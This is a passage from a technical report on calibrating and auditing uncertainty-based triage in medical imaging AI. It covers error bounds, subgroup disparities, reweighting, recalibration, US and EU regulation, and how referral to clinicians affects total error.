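| 11 or more | The bound is probably too low, since a true rate of 3.1% or less would produce this at most 5% of the time |

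Testing often gives an unclear result even for a bin with a low error rate. If a bin's true error rate is 1%, its test set will contain 3 or more errors about a third of the time. A larger test set narrows the range of unclear results.

Eleven errors would be a reason to stop using this bound, but would not show that the method is wrong, because a 95% bound may be too low for one calibration set in twenty. A developer who tests five bins should apply the Bonferroni correction. If the developer moves a threshold after seeing the results, the test set becomes part of the calibration set, and the new threshold must be tested on new data.

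The same check works for bounds on the size of errors. If a bound should hold for 90% of landmarks, the developer counts the landmarks whose error exceeds it and tests whether their share is above 10%.

### What each measure is for

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Is this bin's bound plausible? | Error rate in the bin, with its confidence interval |
| How much will clinicians have to review? | Share of cases in each bin |
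| Which score ranks errors better? | Area under the risk-coverage curve |
| Do stated probabilities match observed frequencies? | Expected calibration error |

Only the first of these tests a bound. The area under the risk-coverage curve depends on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of the score. For a network that is right 96.4% of the time, the area is about 0.036 with an uninformative score and less than 0.001 with a perfect one. Areas are therefore hard to compare between models of different accuracy.

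The expected calibration error (ECE) can look good when a disease is rare. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, describe the problem for language models that look for disorders in medical reports and defer uncertain cases to people. They divide the predicted probabilities of disease into *M* equal ranges and compute

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*) |*h*ₘ − *y*ₘ|, summed over the ranges *m*.

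Here *n*ₘ is the number of cases in range *m*, *n* is the total number of cases, *h*ₘ is the average predicted probability in the range, and *y*ₘ is the share of patients in the range who have the disease. When most patients are healthy, most cases fall in the lowest ranges and dominate the sum.

Suppose a model gives 950 X-rays a 2% probability of pneumonia, and 19 of them (2%) show it. It gives another 50 X-rays a 90% probability, but only 20 of them (40%) show it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, which looks excellent even though 60% of the model's positive predictions are wrong.

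An adaptive version uses groups with equal numbers of cases instead of equal ranges. With ten groups and the pneumonia cases spread evenly, it also gives 0.025, because the 50 badly calibrated X-rays share a group with 50 good ones. Strong and colleagues propose an imbalanced version that replaces the weight *n*ₘ/*n* with

(1 − γ) *n*ₘ/*n* + γ/*M*.

This gives sparse ranges more influence. With their choice of γ = 0.3 and ten ranges, the result for the X-rays rises only to 0.033. A developer would learn more from seeing the 50-percentage-point gap in the one range where it occurs.

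### The spinal tuberculosis study as a worked check

In Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, a network outlined infected tissue on MRI scans of the spine. The researchers developed it on 160 patients from one Chinese hospital and tested it on 50 from two others. The uncertainty score was the average entropy over repeated predictions with dropout. They divided the outside patients into thirds by this score:

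| Uncertainty | Patients | Wrong pixels | Mean Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 2.1% | 0.911 |
| Medium | 17 | 8.7% | 0.852 |
| High | 16 | 18.4% | 0.781 |

The score clearly ranked the outlines on patients from new hospitals. The 95% intervals for the mean Dice scores, calculated from the published standard deviations, are about 0.90 to 0.93, 0.83 to 0.87 and 0.75 to 0.81, and do not overlap.

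But the 2.1% is not a tested bound, because nobody had set a limit for each third beforehand. The researchers also formed the thirds from the outside patients, so the shares had to be equal. The error rates have no intervals, and the first is based on only 17 independent patients, however many pixels their scans contain.

The study includes one properly frozen threshold, an uncertainty of 0.52, which Duan and colleagues chose on patients from the first hospital and applied unchanged to the other two. They called an outline unreliable if its Dice score was below 0.80. Among patients at the other two hospitals whose uncertainty was below the threshold, they report that 89.5% of outlines were reliable, with an interval of 72.8% to 96.3%. That interval matches 25 reliable outlines out of 28.

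Three of the 28 outlines below the threshold were unreliable, which gives a one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound of about 25% on the unreliable share. A hospital that accepted every such outline therefore couldn't rule out that 20% of them would be unreliable. Duan and colleagues suggest that these cases could go straight to automated measurement and surgical planning, which seems premature with this much uncertainty.

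The study's ECE of 0.092 is little help here because the researchers compared the share of wrong pixels with entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, which is not a probability of error. In the high third, for example, the average entropy was 0.79, but 18.4% of pixels were wrong.

The researchers also excluded 90 of the original 300 patients, including 34 with severe metal artefacts and 18 with very small lesions. A hospital will see such patients, but the results do not apply to them. The hospital would also need to repeat the test on later patients, because all the scans came from existing records.

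### Errors in the reference labels

A test compares the AI output with a reference label, which may be wrong. When reference labels miss diagnoses, a bin of negative predictions looks safer than it is. For example, conformal triage fell short of its target for negative predictive value (NPV) on more carefully labelled head scans.

A larger calibration set can make the bound worse. Suppose 2% of the negative labels in a bin are wrong, but the radiologists' reports mention only 60% of the missed disease. With 1,000 calibration cases, the developer would expect to count 12 errors and compute a bound of 1.9%. With 10,000 cases, the developer would expect to count about 120 errors and compute a bound of 1.4%, which is further below the true rate of 2%. If careful rereading established the 60%, the developer could divide the 1.4% bound by 0.6 to get 2.3%, then add a margin because the 60% is also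 an estimate.

That percentage has to come from the accepted bin. If radiologists overlooked subtle disease in the training scans, a network trained on their reports will tend to label similar scans normal. The AI and the reports are then likely to miss disease in the same patients, and the test counts those cases as correct.

Label errors can also make a model's error rate look higher than it is. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, even a perfect model appears to have an error rate of about 1%, so no amount of data could establish a bound below that.

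A panel of experts who read each case independently can reduce both problems. If three readers each miss 20% of cases and their misses are unrelated, a majority vote misses about 10%. In practice the improvement is probably smaller, because a faint lesion is hard for all three to see. Duan and colleagues used outlines drawn by one radiologist and recommend that future work use a consensus of several readers.

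Having the panel check only the cases in which the AI and the original label disagree saves time but biases the result, because the panel can remove errors from the count but can't find those that the AI and the label share. The panel should also read a random sample of the cases in which the two agree.

A biopsy, a later scan or a return to hospital can reveal disease that every reader missed, such as an early cancer on an X-ray labelled normal. Such follow-up takes months or years, however, and some of the disease it finds will have developed after the X-ray. Patients with a positive AI label may also have more follow-up tests than those with a negative one, so even with follow-up, errors among the negatives are more likely to go unnoticed.

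### Auditing accepted cases

Once the system is in use, clinicians still label the referred cases, but nobody fully reviews the accepted ones. Errors in the accepted cases go unnoticed unless a patient returns or someone complains. To estimate how often these errors occur, the hospital has to select accepted cases at random and have an expert read them without seeing the AI output.

Suppose a hospital wants to detect a rise in the error rate among accepted cases from 1% to 3%. It audits these cases in blocks of 262 and raises an alarm if a block contains 6 or more errors. Each block has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm if the rate is still 1%, and an 80% chance of triggering an alarm if the rate has risen to 3%.

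With an audit of 2%, the hospital accepts 13,100 cases while it collects one block. At 100 accepted cases a day, that takes 131 days. A larger audit is faster:

| Share audited | Expert readings per day | Days to complete a block | Extra errors in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 131 | 262 |
| 5% | 5 | 52 | 105 |
| 10% | 10 | 26 | 52 |
| 100% | 100 | 3 | 5 |

The extra errors are those above the original 1%. The hospital can raise the alarm as soon as the sixth error appears, without waiting for the end of the block. At a 3% error rate, the sixth error appears after 200 audited cases on average, or 100 days with a 2% audit. Detection takes longer if the rise begins partway through a block or if the first block ends without an alarm.

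The time needed to complete a block depends on the number of cases audited each day, not the percentage. A hospital network that accepts 1,000 cases a day would complete a block in 13 days with the same 2% audit. Several small hospitals could therefore finish a block sooner by pooling their audits, but a problem at only one of them would be harder to notice.

The calculation also assumes that the original rate was known to be 1%. If the hospital knows only that the rate was below a bound of 2%, it has to show that the rate now exceeds 2%. Detecting a rate of 3% would then take about 1,400 audited cases, or nearly two years at two a day. If the auditors overlook one error in five, the chance that a block detects the rise falls from 80% to about 60%.

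The hospital can also check the share of cases in each bin every week. A sudden change is a reason to audit more cases, but the error rate can change even when the shares are steady, because confident errors stay in the accepted bin.

### When to recalibrate or stop

For a bin with an expected error rate of 1%, a workable rule would be:

- At the fifth error in a block of 262, raise the audit share from 2% to 10% for the rest of the block. If the true rate is still 1%, this happens in about one block in eight.
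- At the sixth error, stop accepting cases in this bin and send them all to clinicians.
- After any error that seriously harms a patient, stop accepting similar cases until someone has found the cause.

The hospital then looks for the cause of the rise. If a software update changed how images reach the model, the hospital can reverse the update and test the old bound again. If the patients or equipment have changed permanently, it needs a new calibration set collected after the change. The hospital should resume accepting cases only when a new bound meets the target and results on a separate test set do not contradict that bound. If no useful threshold meets the target, the hospital has to keep reviewing every case or replace the model.

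The new calibration set can include audited cases. But if the hospital audited 2% of accepted cases and labelled all the referred ones, each audited case has to count 50 times as much as a referred one. Otherwise difficult cases will count for far too much.

### Requirements in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Some of its requirements are binding, while its guidance consists of recommendations.

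The main guidance on AI devices was still a draft in late 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made completing it a priority for the 12 months from October 2026. In the draft, from January 2025, the FDA recommends that developers report:

- every performance estimate with a confidence interval;
- results for subgroups, such as age, sex, disease severity, site and equipment;
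- results at each operating point, meaning each threshold setting that users can choose;
- how experts determined the reference labels.

None of these items sets a maximum error rate. On human oversight, the draft recommends describing who will use the output, what training they need and how much of the work the device automates. A developer of a triage system would therefore have to explain that clinicians do not fully review the accepted cases.

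The FDA recommends that developers provide instructions for any monitoring tools if users need to track a device's performance to keep it safe. If users have to recalibrate the device, the developer should explain when to do so and how to tell that it is necessary. 24x7's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for AI Enabled Devices* notes that the draft also covers how developers should describe their own monitoring after a device goes on sale.

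Recalibration can raise a legal problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission for later changes that need review. To avoid this, a developer can include a predetermined change control plan in the original submission. The FDA announced its final guidance on these plans in the Federal Register (2024). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* explains that a plan should describe the intended changes, how the developer will validate and introduce them, and their likely effects. A plan could presumably cover new thresholds if it fixed the calibration method and the error target in advance.

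The FDA can set binding requirements for particular types of device through special controls. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two new final orders that set such controls. One covers software that analyses images from a swallowed camera capsule, and its controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. For devices based on generative AI, the FDA (2026) requested comments on evaluation and monitoring in an August discussion paper, which imposes no requirements.

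### Requirements in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to evaluate their devices clinically and monitor them after sale. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI. This category includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an independent conformity assessment.

These additional rules do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Four articles of the AI Act matter most for uncertainty-based triage:

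| Article | Main duty |
|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Developers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it |
| 15, accuracy | The system must be appropriately accurate, and its instructions must state the accuracy and how the developer measured it |
| 26, users | Hospitals must assign oversight to competent, trained staff and monitor the system in use |
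| 72, monitoring | Developers must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime |

Article 14 does not require a clinician to check every output of a medical device, so a system that accepts some cases without full review seems compatible with it, provided that staff can notice problems and intervene. Article 15 sets no numerical error limit, so the developer has to justify the error target for each bin.

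Some details may change before 2028. The European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws already give equivalent protection. It may then limit the duties in Articles 14 and 15, but not those in Articles 26 and 72. It must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk AI, which covers quality management.

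In the European Union, devices already on the market before 2 August 2028 are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. For other older devices, the exemption could depend on whether new thresholds count as a significant design change, which the regulation does not specify.

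## Patient groups and new hospitals for which the bounds fail

An error bound applies to the average over all the cases in a bin, so some patients in the bin can face a much higher error rate. Suppose an accepted bin has 10 errors in 1,000 calibration cases. The error rate is 1% and the 95% Clopper-Pearson bound is 1.7%, below a hospital's 2% target. But the error rate could be 0.4% for 900 patients and 6.4% for the other 100 (900 × 0.4% + 100 × 6.4% = 10 errors). The bound would be correct for the bin as a whole, but one patient in ten would face an error rate more than three times the target.

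How high a group's error rate can be depends on the group's size. Its errors cannot outnumber the bin's, so if the bin's error rate is *r* and the group makes up a share π of the bin,

group's error rate ≤ *r*/π.

If a bin's error rate is 1%, the error rate for a group within it can be as high as 2% if the group makes up half the bin, 10% if it makes up a tenth, and 100% if it makes up a hundredth. Small groups are also the hardest to check. With 6 errors among the 100 patients in the example, a separate 95% upper bound on their error rate would be 11.5%.

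The bounds can fail for patients with a dangerous disease. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, prediction sets for seven skin conditions contained the right label as often as intended overall. They did so more often than intended for ordinary moles, which are common, and less often than intended for the other six conditions, including melanoma.

### Why no guarantee covers each patient

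Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that useful guarantees for every individual patient are impossible unless the developer makes assumptions about the data. If one patient in a million has an unusual anatomy on which the model is always wrong, a calibration set of 1,000 cases will almost certainly contain no such patient, so it would look the same if the model were always right about them. Every patient's exact combination of image and history is at least this rare. Without assumptions, the bounds must therefore allow for the worst case for each patient, which makes them useless. A developer can assume that similar patients have similar error rates, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

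Papers on medical AI sometimes promise more. Jessica Hullman, in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, a post on a statistics blog, describes four misreadings:

- **Conformal prediction measures each patient's own uncertainty.** Hullman cites a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that recommends it for this purpose. The method does use the patient's data to build the prediction set, but the 90% still describes an average over patients.
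- **The score behind the prediction sets protects against distribution shift.** The score measures how badly a label fits the model's prediction. It does not test whether the patient resembles those in the training data.
- **Some versions handle shift without further assumptions.** Even the least demanding version Hullman knows of requires the developer to specify a class of shifts in advance.
- **Conformal prediction can only give averages over everyone.** Some versions provide guarantees for chosen groups or classes.

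The last misreading, made by sceptics, is similar to the claim in the abstract of *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that conformal prediction is unreliable for subsets of the data. The paper itself mentions separate calibration sets as a solution.

In the comments, a reader suggested saying that the model cannot classify a given patient at the required level of confidence. Hullman accepts this wording, as long as nobody interprets it as the probability that this patient has the disease.

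### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

Referring uncertain cases usually lowers the average error rate among accepted cases. But in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found on five datasets that the groups with the most errors benefited least.

In a dataset of 156,848 chest X-rays, some showed pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. Such a model does badly on patients with an effusion but no tube or other device, including those not yet diagnosed. As the model withheld more predictions, its average accuracy rose, but accuracy in the group with the lowest accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. On a language task, withholding half of the predictions raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst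 group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when the prediction is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. A confidence threshold τ removes all predictions with margins between −τ and τ, so

accuracy among accepted cases = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)].

In the following invented example, the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1:

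| Group's mean margin | Accuracy with no threshold | Accuracy with τ = 1 | Share accepted with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 65% | 33% |
| −0.2 | 42% | 35% | 33% |

The gap between the first two groups grows from 26 to 31 points. In the third group, accuracy falls because most of the confident predictions are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove more generally that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

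They also compared each model with an imaginary one that withholds the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them at random, regardless of group. The real confidence scores did worse for the worst group. To do at least as well at every threshold, a score has to satisfy

*f*(others) / *f*(worst) ≤ error rate of others / error rate of worst,

where *f* is the density of predictions with a confidence near zero, the first to go when the threshold rises. If the worst group has a 20% error rate and the others 5%, the worst group needs at least four times the density of very uncertain predictions. A model that is equally unsure about both groups does not meet this condition.

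One remedy is to train the model to minimise error in the group where error is highest. In the experiments, this made accuracy more similar across groups, and abstention then helped the worst-performing group as well. Small gaps remained on the X-rays. The training also requires group labels, which hospitals may not have.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups. An AI system that withholds uncertain predictions therefore withholds them more often for patients in these groups, who benefit less from the system if its predictions are useful.

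*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) compares a new model with a standard one by age group. The new model's ordinary AUROC was about the same for patients aged 18 to 45 (0.824) and over 60 (0.832). Its selective AUROC, which also reflects how well it chooses which predictions to withhold, was 0.723 for the younger group and 0.863 for the older, compared with 0.559 and 0.631 for the standard model. The new model improved selective AUROC in every age group, but the gap between the youngest and oldest nearly doubled.

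A shared threshold can also produce unequal errors even when the model ranks patients equally well in every group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026) covers 117 chest X-ray models. In one hospital's data, none had a significant race difference in AUROC, but 107 had one in false positive rates. That threshold separated positive from negative labels, but a shared uncertainty threshold could presumably have a similar effect. Developers should therefore check errors and coverage by group at the threshold they intend to use.

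### Separate bounds for each group

A hospital that knows which patient groups matter can calculate a separate bound for each group, using only that group's calibration cases, as Mondrian conformal prediction does for bins. This requires enough calibration cases in every group.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, tested shared and separate bounds on forecasts of Alzheimer's disease markers, using 400 people from one research cohort and 658 from another. They chose the highest-risk group for each of several attributes before looking at the results. In 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target, at least one of the two methods left that group more than a percentage point below its target coverage. (The abstract attributes all 57 failures to shared bounds, but the published coverage figures do not support this.)

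The table shows results from the smaller cohort with a 95% target:

| High-risk group | Shared bound | Separate bound | Repaired bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| More severe dementia | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |
| Aged 80 or over | 97.1% | 92.2% | 96.1% |

The first two rows are based on only 45 and 40 visits. Even so, the separate bounds failed for all nine groups in these results, and the shared bound failed for one.

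A shared bound is too narrow for groups in which very large errors are more common, and more data would not help. Separate bounds for each group fail when groups are small. Each round of the experiment had about 73 calibration patients, and only a few of them belonged to the rarest groups. A finite 95% bound requires at least 19 cases. For groups with fewer, Zhong and colleagues used the largest observed error instead of an infinite bound, which gives an expected coverage of *n*/(*n* + 1), or 80% for four patients.

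Their repair pools calibration errors from different rounds and calculates a separate bound for each group, never letting a group's bound fall below the shared one. The intervals for the first two groups in the table became 1.6 times as wide as the pooled shared intervals.

With the shared bound, coverage fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points for groups defined by genetic risk or disease severity. The average shortfall for demographic groups was zero, but coverage was still about 5 points too low for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points too low for people with less education. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) also reports low coverage for Black and Asian participants, which group-specific bounds corrected by widening the intervals.

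The number of cases needed rises quickly with the number of groups. Two sexes, three age bands and four ethnic groups make 24 combinations. For a 1% bound on the error rate to hold in all 24 at once with 95% probability, each combination needs 615 accepted cases without an error (a single bound needs 299), or 14,760 in total if the combinations are equally common. If the rarest combination makes up 1% of accepted cases, a developer who samples at random needs about 61,500 accepted cases to get 615 from that combination.

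Methods that share information between overlapping groups still need a lot of data. In a test on online comments with 16 overlapping groups, *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) performed best with an average of more than 500 calibration cases per group, and coverage was closest to the target in groups with more than 2,000.

Coverage can be equal across the chosen groups but still differ within them. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) gives the example of equal coverage for men and women alongside large differences within occupations. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proposes a method that needs no group labels, partly because earlier fixes often made the prediction sets much larger.

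Larger prediction sets may be less useful to the people who read them. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, gave prediction sets to human participants and found that sets with equal coverage across groups led to more unequal outcomes than sets calibrated for everyone together. They recommend equalising set size instead, which would give up equal coverage.

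### Changed prevalence and reweighting

A bin's error rate also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose 10% of sick patients and 80% of healthy patients fall in the low-risk bin, and the system labels everyone in it healthy. For 1,000 patients:

| | 5% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients in the bin | 5 of 50 | 20 of 200 |
| Healthy patients in the bin | 760 of 950 | 640 of 800 |
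| Share of all patients in the bin | 76.5% | 66.0% |
| Miss rate (sick patients as a share of the bin) | 0.65% | 3.0% |

A bin that met a 1% error target in a screening clinic would have three times that error rate in a hospital where the disease is four times as common. Checking for unusual images would not reveal the problem, because each patient looks like those in the calibration set. Rava and Gang's limits on errors within each true class still hold when prevalence changes, because the model misses 10% of sick patients in both settings.

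Reweighting corrects the estimate without new labels. Each calibration case receives a weight equal to the prevalence of its class at the new hospital divided by its prevalence in the calibration set. Sick patients get a weight of 20/5 = 4, and healthy patients get 80/95 ≈ 0.84. The weighted bin then contains 5 × 4 = 20 sick patients and 760 × 80/95 = 640 healthy ones, which gives the correct estimate of 20/660 ≈ 3.0%.

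The hospital has to know the prevalence of the condition among its own patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* suggests using patient records from past years. The hospital could also estimate prevalence from the share of its patients who fall in the bin. Suppose the bin receives 10% of patients with the condition and 80% of those without it. If 66% of all patients fall in the bin, solving 10% × π + 80% × (1 − π) = 66% gives a prevalence π of 20%.

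Both calculations assume that sick patients at the new hospital resemble those in the calibration set, and likewise for healthy patients. This assumption is often doubtful. For example, an emergency department may see more advanced disease than a screening clinic, and advanced disease is usually easier to detect. Reweighting calibration data from the clinic would then overestimate the miss rate in the emergency department.

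Reweighting also magnifies sampling error. The 10% estimate comes from 5 of 50 sick patients, and its 95% upper limit is 19.9%. Even if the 80% for healthy patients is exact, the miss rate at 20% prevalence could therefore be as high as 5.9%, compared with the bin's Clopper-Pearson bound of 1.4% at the original prevalence.

Reweighting can also correct for a different mix of patients. In the opening example, the error rate was 0.4% for 90% of the bin and 6.4% for the other 10%. At a hospital where the two groups are equally common, the average would be 3.4%. The weight for each type of patient *x* is

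*w*(*x*) = share of *x* at the new hospital / share of *x* in the calibration set.

The weighted bound assumes that patients of the same type have the same chance of an error at both hospitals. It also requires the calibration set to contain every type of patient the new hospital sees, because otherwise the formula divides by zero. The weights are easy to estimate by counting patients of each age and sex, but much harder to estimate for whole images.

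### New scanners and local recalibration

When a new scanner or staining method changes the images, the simplest repair is to recalibrate on local cases. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker trained networks to recognise tumour tissue in slides from three clinics. Coverage met its target on other images from those clinics but not on images from two further clinics. After recalibration on 1,000 images from the new clinics, coverage met the target there too.

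That result probably makes recalibration look easier than it is. The images were small squares cut from only 50 slides, so squares from one slide may have appeared in both calibration and testing. A hospital needs the bound to hold for slides from future patients, and 1,000 squares from a few slides provide much less information about future patients than data from 1,000 patients would.

Local recalibration assumes only that future patients will resemble the local calibration cases, but experts have to label those cases. A 2% error bound on a bin requires at least 149 accepted cases, and more if any of them are wrong. Recalibration also doesn't change the model, so if the model makes more errors on the new scanner's images, a valid threshold will accept fewer cases and may accept none. If the scanner or the patients change again, the hospital has to repeat the labeling and recalibration.

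### Early HIV suspicion in Spanish clinical notes

Morales-Sánchez and colleagues developed their system on data from 13,642 patients at one hospital in Madrid, of whom 2,072 counted as suspected HIV cases. The system checks separately for ambiguity and distance. The ambiguity check uses conformal prediction and passes a prediction only if the conformal set contains exactly one label.

The table gives results for ensembles of ten models. The tolerance is the share of prediction sets allowed to miss the true label:

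| Model | Tolerance | Patients accepted | Suspected cases referred | F2 among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic language model | 1% | 47.8% | 50.5% | 0.973 |
| Model with distance-preserving layers | 1% | 67.7% | 33.2% | 0.982 |
| Model with distance-preserving layers | 2% | 77.4% | 24.8% | 0.969 |
| Model with distance-preserving layers | 5% | 91.3% | 10.2% | 0.913 |

Morales-Sánchez and colleagues call the first row a coverage collapse. The strict tolerance caused it, not a distribution shift, since the test patients came from the same hospital. The small number of suspected cases may also have contributed, because the conformal check calibrates each class separately and one validation fold had only about 183 suspected cases. With 183 cases ranked from most to least typical, a 99% target sets the threshold at case ⌈0.99 × 184⌉ = 183, which is the least typical one. At 95%, the eight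 least typical cases would not affect the threshold.

Using the system at a different hospital could cause a problem that neither check would detect. A patient counted as suspected if a doctor had ordered an HIV test for clinical reasons, and doctors differ in when they order one. The same notes could therefore have different correct labels at two hospitals. In the test set, the system accepted 62 false positives at the 5% tolerance. Terms for hepatitis C and tuberculosis strongly influenced these predictions, and guidelines recommend an HIV test for patients with either disease. A hospital that followed the guidelines more closely might have tested some of these patients, which would have made those predictions correct.

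Reweighting does not correct for a change in what the label means, so a new hospital would need its own labels. Morales-Sánchez and colleagues expect the distance thresholds would also need recalibration elsewhere, and warn that fixed thresholds may fail as patients change over time.

### Unfamiliar slides in lung cancer diagnosis

A new disease is a more basic problem because the correct answer may not be among the model's labels. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes two common types of lung cancer on tissue slides. It removes ambiguous regions of the slide and uses conformal prediction to return one cancer type or both. When it returns both, a pathologist decides. Its network also preserves distances between inputs, which helps identify slides unlike the training data.

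On slides with one of the two cancers, the system worked as intended. With a 95% target and 89 test patients, it referred about 15 and reduced wrong diagnoses from 14 to fewer than 4. As with other ordinary prediction sets, the guarantee does not limit errors among the single answers. With a 99% target, a version that kept the ambiguous regions got 1.9% of its single answers wrong.

Zhang and colleagues then added an equal number of slides of non-cancerous lung tissue. Coverage fell to 47.7%, close to the expected average of about 47.5%, because the prediction sets contain the correct label for about 95% of the cancer slides and for none of the others. Recalibration cannot fix this, because even a set with both cancer types omits the correct label for healthy tissue.

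Detecting the unfamiliar slides first can help. With a threshold that caught 98% of them, coverage rose to 93.1%, but the detector also rejected 13.1% of the cancer slides. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the unfamiliar slides were cancers from other organs, and catching 99% of them meant rejecting 39% of the lung cancer slides.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common unfamiliar slides are. If they make up 10 slides in every 1,000, the 98% threshold would catch nearly all 10 but also send about 130 familiar slides to pathologists. Without the detector, average coverage would fall by only about one percentage point, but the system could diagnose cancer in up to 10 people whose slides show none. Versions of TRUECAM built on two larger pretrained pathology models offer a better trade-off, separating the two kinds of slide with AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.993, compared with 0.960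 for the original network.

When its detector misses unfamiliar slides, TRUECAM returns both cancer types more often, which brought average coverage back to about 95%. The added coverage presumably comes from the cancer slides, since no set of cancer types can be right for healthy tissue. The average then meets its target, but patients whose unfamiliar slides go undetected still get a wrong answer.

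Detection works only if the network responds differently to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. The developer also needs examples of unfamiliar inputs to choose a threshold, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of unfamiliar slide could still be classified as familiar.

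## Reviewers' errors and the accuracy of the whole system

A bound on an accepted bin limits the AI's errors in that bin. It does not limit the errors that clinicians make on referred cases. If *c* is the coverage, *r*ₐ the selective risk and *r*ₕ the reviewers' error rate on referred cases, then

total error = *c* × *r*ₐ + (1 − *c*) × *r*ₕ.

Suppose a system accepts 80% of cases with a 1% error rate:

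| Reviewers' error rate on referred cases | Errors from accepted cases | Errors from referred cases | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 15% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 3.8% |

In the last row, clinicians read a fifth of the cases, and those cases account for nearly four fifths of the errors. Halving the AI's error rate on accepted cases would lower the overall error rate only to 3.4%.

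The reviewers' error rate has to be measured on referred cases, because a radiologist's average over all cases can be much lower. Suppose a radiologist is wrong on 15% of the referred cases and would be right on all the others. If the radiologist read every case, the total error would be 3%, which is better than the 3.8% with the AI.

### Comparing the two expected errors

Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every referral. If a clinician then decides the case, the loss depends on how likely the clinician is to be wrong, which varies from case to case. When all errors count equally, the best rule, as Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give it, is to refer case *x* when

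P(clinician correct | *x*) > max P(*y* | *x*), with the maximum over all labels *y*.

The right side is the probability that the most likely label is correct. An uncertainty score estimates only this side. In an invented example, a hospital has three types of case:

| Type of case | Share | AI error rate | Clinician error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 80% | 1% | 2% |
| Blurred image | 10% | 30% | 28% |
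| Rare disease | 10% | 20% | 5% |

If clinicians can review only 10% of cases and those are chosen by uncertainty, they review the blurred images, and the total error is 5.6%. If the cases are chosen by comparing the AI's error rate with the clinicians', they review the rare diseases instead, and the total error is 4.3%. Reviewing both groups doubles their work and lowers the total error only to 4.1%. If they review every case, the total error rises to 4.9%, because they make more errors than the AI on clear images.

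A case that is hard for the model may also be hard for a clinician, depending on why it is hard. A specialist may do well where the model lacked training data, but probably not where the image is blurred. If a model had learned everything an image can reveal, a clinician could do better only with extra information, such as the patient's history.

The same information makes the rule hard to learn. Suppose two X-rays look identical to the system, but one patient's notes settle the diagnosis. The system has to refer both or neither. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the component that chooses between the model and the clinician must be calibrated finely enough to identify where each is better. They conclude that this calibration can't be achieved when the clinician relies on information the system cannot observe.

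Learning-to-defer methods train a model to choose between answering and passing the case to a person. The training data must include people's answers as well as the true labels. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, trace the approach to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues. Their method compared the model's confidence with the human's, but its training objective did not reliably lead to the best rule for when to defer. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag proposed an objective that does, given enough data.

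### Dividing a fixed number of readings

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, gave an early general statement of the problem. Let *g*(*x*) be the AI's error on case *x*, and *f*(*x*, *k*) the doctors' error after *k* units of effort, such as *k* separate readings. The hospital chooses a set *S* of cases for the AI alone and a set *T* for doctors, to minimise

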